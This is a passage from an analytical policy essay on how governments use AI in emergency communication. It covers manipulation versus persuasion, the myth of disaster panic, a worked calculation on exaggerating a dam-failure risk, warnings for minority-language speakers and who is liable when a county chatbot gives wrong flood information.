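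The British policy lists no penalties and names no outside body to enforce it. Members of Parliament can question ministers about a bad message, and journalists can ask for documents under freedom of information law, but both first need a reason to suspect that AI was involved.

That is a problem in all four systems, because people can't tell from a well-written notice whether a model drafted it or how closely anyone read it. An investigator would need the original draft, the incident log, the approved text and the time of each step. None of the rules compared here clearly requires an agency to publish these records after an emergency.

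## When may a government steer opinion in an emergency?

A message can be correctly labeled and approved by a careful reviewer and still be part of an effort that no government should make. Open, truthful persuasion to get people out of danger is easy to justify. Deceiving people for their own good is much harder to justify, although simply weighing the benefits against the harms doesn't rule it out. Hiding criticism of officials is harder still to justify, because it usually protects the officials rather than the public.

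### Why emergencies are different

In ordinary life a government can publish the facts and let people decide, but in an emergency one person's decision often affects other people's safety. Drivers who ignore a one-way evacuation plan can block the road for ambulances, and a rescuer may die trying to save somebody who refused to leave. An emergency also leaves no time for a long public argument, since people may have only an hour to correct a mistaken belief about a flood.

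Rumours can do harm in that hour, or over the weeks of an epidemic. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Taiwan FactCheck Center published a list of dangerous false cures that fact-checkers had found around the world. One was gargling with Betadine, a skin disinfectant that can injure the mouth and throat. In Delhi, about 200 people gathered to drink cow urine as protection against the virus, despite a ban on gatherings, risking other people's health as well as their own.

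Some Chinese writers think generative AI strengthens the case for intervening. An article in the trade publication *数字经济* (*Digital Economy*, 2026) warns that fake videos now match voices, lips and expressions closely enough to fool most people, and that models may learn from the fakes. In *Application and Risk Mitigation of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Policy Dissemination*, Shi and Zhang (2025) worry that officials are losing their role as gatekeepers and that rumours about policy will multiply.

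These are good reasons for governments to speak early and often, and to urge or sometimes order people to leave. But they don't show that the truth would fail to persuade people, which an official would have to show to justify deceiving the public.

### The argument from public order

Chinese scholars often argue more broadly that guidance protects society from disorder as well as from the disaster itself. Ding and Chen (2024) make this argument in *Theoretical Thinking on Precise Analysis of Public Sentiment*, where they distinguish public opinion, which people express openly, from public sentiment, which includes feelings they keep to themselves. Resentment can build up unseen for years and spread quickly from person to person. They argue that a disaster or a corruption case may then set it off, which overwhelms people psychologically and disrupts social order. On this view, an official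 who calms the public after an explosion is also preventing social disorder.

Ding and Chen also write that much of the risk comes from the people's own wishes, not from hostile forces, and that officials must not treat the public as an enemy. They want officials to deal with hardship before anger builds, and to release information so that rumours don't take its place. When the public calls for an answer, officials may not pretend not to know, change the subject or stay silent. By this standard, the Zhanggong propaganda office's cheerful posts after the Shanshan riots were bad guidance.

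Several other Chinese writers favour information over suppression. Liu (2020) gathered three experts' views for the state newspaper China Daily in *Sufficient truth best prescription to kill rumors*, published the day before Li Wenliang died. One of the experts argued that only enough true information can end rumours. Chen and Ou, in *Legal Enforcement and Trust Mechanism in Rumor Governance of Public Crisis*, link the spread of unofficial accounts to distrust of what the government publishes. If they are right, guidance that damages trust will produce more rumours.

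In *Governance Approaches of Public Opinion*, Zhang Wenxiang (2025) argues that the state must be involved because technology companies can now use AI to distort public debate. But he thinks overly rigid control has made debate in China brittle. He compares the government to a plant's main shoot, which can stop the side buds from growing. He wants officials to tolerate more and let ordinary users spread accurate information.

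"Order" has no clear limit, which is a problem for these arguments. Ding and Chen call for monitoring the whole internet day and night, and their idea of public sentiment includes feelings nobody has expressed. Anger about a neglected dam counts as a threat to order, even though it may get the dam repaired. They also demand that officials respond to the public, but this helps only if the officials accept that the complaint is justified. Zhang's tolerance is limited too, since he wants officials to enlist opinion leaders and promote content that creates a positive mood.

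A Chinese article on how criminal law treats online rumours, *网络谣言刑事治理的理念、路径与方案*, argues that they are not much more harmful than older kinds, and that spreading one should not be a crime if it causes disorder only on the internet. China's highest court had been much stricter in 2013, when it introduced three-year sentences for "libelous" posts, including some that damaged the national image, according to Quartz.

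### When influence becomes manipulation

The main moral objection to steering opinion is that it can bypass people's judgement. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's power to decide. It contrasts manipulation with persuasion and coercion, which people can recognise. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to the person. Coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but the person still understands what is happening.

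In a flood, officials persuade a resident if they tell her the water will reach her street by six and offer her a seat on a bus. They coerce her if they threaten to arrest her for staying. They manipulate her if they run fake accounts that pose as her neighbours and say they have all left. A resident who is forced out at least knows who did it and can challenge the order afterwards, while one who is tricked may never find out, though Susser and colleagues don't claim that coercion is less bad than manipulation.

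People can be manipulated even when everything they are told about the danger is true. The invented neighbours could give the correct flood depth and the right road and still manipulate her by making her think that people she knows have decided it's time to leave. In a second article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser and colleagues add that online manipulation targets people's weaknesses. For example, a model might learn from a woman's old posts that her brother drowned, and mention drowning whenever she hesitates.

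Emotional messages are harder to classify. Susser and colleagues discuss the philosopher Robert Noggle's influential theory that manipulators push people's beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. Fear suits an ammonia leak, so a frightening warning about one can be honest. Susser and colleagues think the theory misses what is distinctive about manipulation, because friends who openly tempt someone to drink may cause a bad decision without manipulating anyone.

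The two accounts can disagree about official media. Cao and Nong (2025) studied how three mainstream Chinese outlets used emotion on WeChat during public emergencies, and described a progression from mobilising emotion to guiding and then governing it. Readers know which outlet is posting, so the influence is not obviously hidden. But if an outlet answers anger about a failed alarm with stories that make readers proud of the rescue crews, it may be replacing an emotion that fits the facts. It is worth asking both whether officials are hiding something and whether they are making people believe or feel something the facts don't support.

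Defenders of manipulation could argue that someone who drowns has no choices left to respect, but this is more persuasive as a reason to lie to one confused man to get him out of a burning house than as a policy for a whole town. Residents often know things that officials don't, and a message that bypasses their judgement makes no use of that knowledge. One may have seen that the bridge on the evacuation route has gone, and another may have a mother who would not survive the journey.

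### Who corrects the government?

Officials make mistakes in emergencies, and others can correct those mistakes only if they can find out the facts and publish them. A government that issues the official account and removes rival ones loses this protection. The Wuhan police's reprimand of Li Wenliang is the best-known example, but the problem isn't limited to one-party states.

The legal scholar Lin Chun-yuan reviewed Taiwanese court rulings on pandemic rumours and found that judges mostly took the authorities' published information as the truth, the Taiwan FactCheck Center reported. Courts punished nearly everyone charged under the special epidemic laws but rarely punished people under the ordinary law on public order. Some of the rumours were no doubt false and harmful, but a court that checks claims against the government's own statements can't discover that the government was wrong.

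China's Emergency Response Law gives officials a wide role in deciding what the public hears. Article 7 requires them to publish accurate information when "false or incomplete" information may affect social stability. This rule is harmless if officials only add facts, but it would be dangerous as a reason for deleting posts, because almost every early report is incomplete. Once a local government has issued an alert, Article 66 also requires it to "manage" news reporting of its forecasts and assessments.

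Such controls may also outlast the emergency. A reporter who had spent six years at the state-owned China Media Group told Aw that many pandemic media restrictions had become entrenched. He said reporters previously had more freedom to find their own interviewees, even if a minder came along. This is one anonymous account, but the same reporter welcomed the revised emergency law, so he had no obvious wish to make the controls look bad.

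Software could make this problem worse. A campaign run by county staff tends to stop when they return to their usual jobs after a flood, but a model that monitors posts or writes replies can keep running at little cost until somebody decides to switch it off.

### Do people panic?

Decades of disaster research suggest that people rarely panic, although officials often cite the risk of panic to justify withholding or softening bad news. The sociologist Clarke (2002) describes a US survey, begun in 1944, of the effects of bombing on German and Japanese cities. The survey recorded terrible suffering but little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

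Peacetime disasters show the same pattern. According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, the University of Delaware's Disaster Research Center studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance. Panic usually requires several conditions at once:

- people think they are about to be trapped in a confined space
- the ways out seem to be closing quickly
- flight seems to be the only way to survive
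- nobody is there to help

Even then, panic usually involves few people and doesn't last long. These conditions could arise in a burning nightclub, but they are unlikely in a town that has six hours to leave before a flood. Warning the town early makes them less likely, because people can leave while the roads are still open.

Lanard and Sandman (2005) argue in *Tsunami Risk Communication* that officials and journalists often mistake caution for panic. Fire Adapted Communities Learning Network, a US wildfire group, uses "panic" for irrational, maladaptive or antisocial behaviour, which doesn't include being frightened or leaving quickly. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, thousands of people fled to higher ground when they heard that an aftershock might cause another wave. No wave came, and the media reported that they had panicked. Lanard and Sandman also report that fear of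 causing panic had helped to keep officials from warning people about the first, deadly tsunami.

People can still do things that are sensible for each of them but bad for everyone, such as buying all the bottled water or filling one road with cars. The remedy is better information and planning, such as telling people how much water the shops have or which district should leave first, because hiding the danger would only delay the rush.

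The belief that people panic in disasters persists despite the evidence against it. *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003) found it spreading again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, along with the idea that a strict chain of command manages disasters best. The Fire Adapted Communities Learning Network reports that some US responders hesitate to send early wildfire warnings because of this belief. It contrasts them with the fire authorities in New South Wales, Australia, who told several communities that "it is too late to leave" and that they should seek shelter. The CrisiText prompt advises against alarming terms, which shows how easily the same belief can enter an automated system.

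### Should officials exaggerate?

The opposite temptation is to exaggerate a danger so that more people leave. In an invented example, 1,000 people live below a dam that has a 10 per cent chance of failing tonight. An honest warning would persuade 70 per cent of them to leave. An exaggerated one, saying that the dam is about to burst, would persuade 90 per cent.

Officials want as few people as possible in the valley if the dam fails. The expected number is the chance of failure multiplied by the number who stay. This is 0.1 × 300, or 30 people, for the honest warning and 0.1 × 100, or 10, for the exaggerated one. If this were the only emergency the valley ever faced, exaggeration would leave fewer people in danger.

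Now suppose that the valley later faces a second danger with the same odds. The honest warning persuades 70 per cent again, because a dam that holds doesn't contradict a warning that it might fail. After the exaggerated warning, there is a 90 per cent chance that the dam held and residents experienced a false alarm. Call the share who obey the next exaggerated warning in that case *c*. In the other 10 per cent of cases the dam failed, and 90 per cent obey again. The expected number in danger the second time is

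1,000 × 0.1 × [0.9 × (1 − *c*) + 0.1 × 0.1] = 90 × (1 − *c*) + 1

| Expected number in danger | Honest | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| First event | 30 | 10 |
| Second event | 30 | 90 × (1 − *c*) + 1 |
| Total | 60 | 90 × (1 − *c*) + 11 |

The totals are equal when *c* is about 0.46. Honesty leaves fewer people in danger over the two events if the false alarm cuts compliance with the next exaggerated warning below about 46 per cent, and exaggeration does if compliance stays above that.

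Research on false alarms gives little reason to expect such a large fall in compliance, from 90 to 46 per cent. The best evidence of harm comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where a higher share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, which is a typical difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. If deaths rise in proportion to the number who stay, 112 to 129 people would stay in the valley instead of 100, so compliance would still be at least 87 per cent. Exaggeration would then leave about 23 people in danger over the two events, compared with 60 if the government were honest.

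*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found even less harm from false alarms. The actual false-alarm rate in people's counties did not predict whether they took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. By contrast, the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) cites research in which warnings for hazards with many false alarms became less effective at prompting early action over time.

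These studies, however, concern forecasters who expected a tornado and were wrong, whereas the officials in the valley knew that the dam would probably hold. If a journalist finds the engineers' estimate, residents will learn that the county misled them, which is likely to reduce their trust more than an honest mistake would. The UCL centre advises agencies to be transparent because this can reduce scepticism, but an agency that exaggerated can't explain its reasoning without admitting that it did so. Nobody seems to have measured how far compliance falls after such a discovery.

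The result also depends on how many warnings the valley gets. If the first false alarm lowers compliance permanently, the break-even point rises to 58 per cent over three events and to about 67 per cent over ten. Improving the honest warning also raises it. If a clearer message and free buses get 80 per cent of people to leave, the break-even point for two events is 68 per cent. But residents may lose some faith in honest warnings too. If only 60 per cent obey the honest warning after the dam has held once, the break-even point falls to about 36 per cent.

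The table also leaves out the harm that evacuating can do. Exaggeration makes 200 more people leave each time. On average, this keeps 20 more out of danger and sends 180 on an unnecessary journey. For most of them this means a bad night, but moving a patient from intensive care can be fatal.

The decision arguably shouldn't rest on these numbers, because the calculation assumes that officials know the true risk and care only about residents' safety. The better reason for honesty may be that officials have interests of their own. An official who fears blame for deaths has a reason to exaggerate the risk, and one who neglected the dam has a reason to play it down. Both could use a rule that lets officials distort a risk for a good purpose, and residents couldn't tell them apart.

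An honest warning can still be forceful. If a dam has a 10 per cent chance of failing, officials can truthfully say, "The dam could fail tonight. If it does, water will reach Mill Street in 12 minutes. Leave now." This gives people a good reason to go, because a one-in-ten chance of drowning is very high.

### Testing real uses

A simple way to detect manipulation is to ask whether the method would still work if officials explained it publicly. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test for political action in 1795. The test fits Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation well, because influence that has to stay hidden usually fails. A flood warning passes, and a chatbot that corrects rumours can pass too, since Costello and colleagues found that their chatbot still reduced false beliefs when participants knew it would try to change their minds. The American accounts that posed as Filipinos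 fail, because their posts depended on readers not knowing that the US military wrote them.

The publicity test is not enough, though, because coercion doesn't depend on secrecy. Police can announce that they will delete every post about a protest, and the deletions will still work. Limiting coercion therefore also requires a test of whether the measure is justified.

Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a government may restrict expression only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The restriction must also be proportionate, meaning officials should choose the least intrusive measure that would work. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, Article 4 lets governments suspend some rights, but only as far as the situation strictly requires.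 The United States, Britain and all EU countries have ratified the treaty. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, and Singapore has not joined.

China's law contains a similar principle. Article 10 of the Emergency Response Law requires measures to match the nature, degree and extent of the likely harm. When officials have several options, they should choose the one that best protects people's rights, and adjust it as conditions change. The reprimand of Li would also fail this standard.

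These rules limit censorship better than they limit propaganda. A government that floods a hashtag with its own posts has not banned anyone from speaking, so it can argue that it has restricted nothing. The covenant also protects the right to hold opinions without interference, but how far this right protects against manipulation is less settled. The publicity test is useful because it applies to hidden posts, which a test designed for bans may miss.

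Steering should also end with the emergency. Article 70 of the Chinese law requires governments to cancel an alert immediately once the danger has passed, and Article 86 requires them to stop their emergency measures. Article 85 requires officials to use personal information from an emergency only for the response and to destroy it afterwards, unless they need it for evidence or an investigation. These rules are good, but Article 86 also lets officials continue "necessary measures" to prevent new public security incidents, and an official who sees angry posts as the start of unrest could use this to keep monitoring them.

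Finally, people need a way to object, so they must know that opinion is being steered and who is responsible. The table applies all four tests to uses from China, the United States and elsewhere.

| Use | Would it work in public? | Necessary and proportionate? | Does it end? | Can people object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed flood warning | Yes | Yes, if the risk is real | Yes, with an all-clear | Yes, to the agency |
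| Chatbot that openly corrects rumours | Yes | Usually, if its facts are current | If the agency sets a date | Yes, and they can argue back |
| Searching posts for rescue requests | Yes | If the agency collects nothing else | Only if it deletes the data | If it tells people |
| Zhanggong's posts after unrest | Mostly not | No, officials could have answered questions | It recurs with each event | Not without a leak |
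| US posts against Chinese vaccines | No | No, they put health at risk | A later administration ended it | Filipinos had no practical way |
| Deleting posts about Jiangyou | Yes | No, not across the board | No clear end | Very little |

Some of these answers are open to dispute. Zhanggong's posts might still have pushed down other topics if each had carried the propaganda office's name, but readers and platforms could have filtered them out. In Jiangyou, deleting a post that gave a police officer's home address and called for an attack could have been proportionate. Removing videos of police beating protesters was disproportionate because the videos were evidence of the harm.

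The tests can also give different results for different uses of the same software. An agency could comfortably tell the public that it uses a simulated audience to find confusing sentences, but not that it uses one to find ways to distract people.

### Fairness between language groups

A warning can pass all these tests and still be unfair if some residents can't read it. Article 11 of China's emergency law provides special protection for children, older people, disabled people, pregnant and breastfeeding women, and people who need urgent medical care, but it doesn't mention people who speak another language. The international covenant bars governments from discriminating on the basis of language, even when they suspend rights in an emergency.

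Suppose a town has 9,000 speakers of the main language and 1,000 speakers of another. Officials have a checked warning in the main language, but they must wait 15 minutes for someone to check the model's translation. Holding back the first version until both are ready would treat both groups equally, but it would put 9,000 people at greater risk without helping the other 1,000. Sending the unchecked translation is also risky, as the faulty Bulgarian warnings in the CrisiLangs tests suggest.

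It is best to have translators check basic warnings, such as "Flood danger: go to high ground now", before an emergency. Officials can then send them to everyone immediately and add details in each language as somebody checks them. Agencies should then record how much later each language group got its full warning and how many errors it contained, because an average for the whole town would hide a bad result for a tenth of its residents.

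Helping the smaller group is often also the most effective use of money. If better wording persuaded another 2 per cent of the 9,000 to leave, 180 more people would go. If a proper translation raised compliance among the 1,000 from 30 to 60 per cent, 300 more would go. But if the smaller group had only 100 people, the translation would persuade just 30 more, and better wording would look like the better investment. A town that always chose the option that persuaded more people would never translate for its smallest communities, so it needs a minimum standard for every group.

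Fairness also applies to other government uses of language technology, such as the monitoring that China is developing in Tibetan. If officials can read a Tibetan speaker's complaint but can't send her a reliable landslide warning, she is exposed to surveillance without getting the benefit of the technology. It is reasonable to require that a government be able to warn people in their language before it monitors them in that language.

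### Who is responsible for an automated message?

Suppose a county's chatbot loses its connection to the alert service and so tells a family that no flood warning is in force. They stay at home and the flood injures them. The county, the company that sold the chatbot, the developer of the model and the official who approved the system could each blame one of the others.

The county should be accountable to the family. It chose to use the chatbot, put its name on the answers and could have switched it off, and the family can find the county much more easily than a software supplier. Article 20 of the Chinese law similarly makes a government that sets up an emergency command centre legally responsible for the centre's decisions, orders and measures. Nothing in the article suggests that this changes if a model drafted the order. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answer counts as a decision,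 order or measure.

The county can then recover its costs from the supplier if the contract says who must detect a failed connection. Without such a clause, the county may have to pay for a fault that only the supplier could have fixed. Article 100 of the Chinese law makes organisations and individuals liable if they break the law and make an emergency worse, but the law sets no specific duties for AI suppliers.

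Individual officials should be responsible for what they could reasonably have checked. Article 95 allows discipline for both leaders and the staff directly involved, and requires the authorities to consider the causes, the consequences and how far each person was at fault. If the duty officer has two minutes to approve a draft, and her superiors gave her a warning in Bulgarian that she couldn't read, the fault is mainly theirs. Punishing her, though easy because her name is on the approval, would leave the next officer with the same impossible job.

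Penalties also affect what officials say. Officials who are punished only for warning too late will tend to warn too often, while those punished for every false alarm will wait too long. A fair inquiry would judge the dam warning by what officials knew when they sent it, whether or not the dam held.

In *Exploring the Challenges of Generative AI on Public Sector Communication in Europe*, Lovari and De Rosa (2025) interviewed leading communicators in European governments and EU institutions, who spoke of new responsibilities towards citizens, institutions and the media that come with AI. These responsibilities will do little for the injured family unless the county keeps a record of the chatbot's answers and the data behind them.
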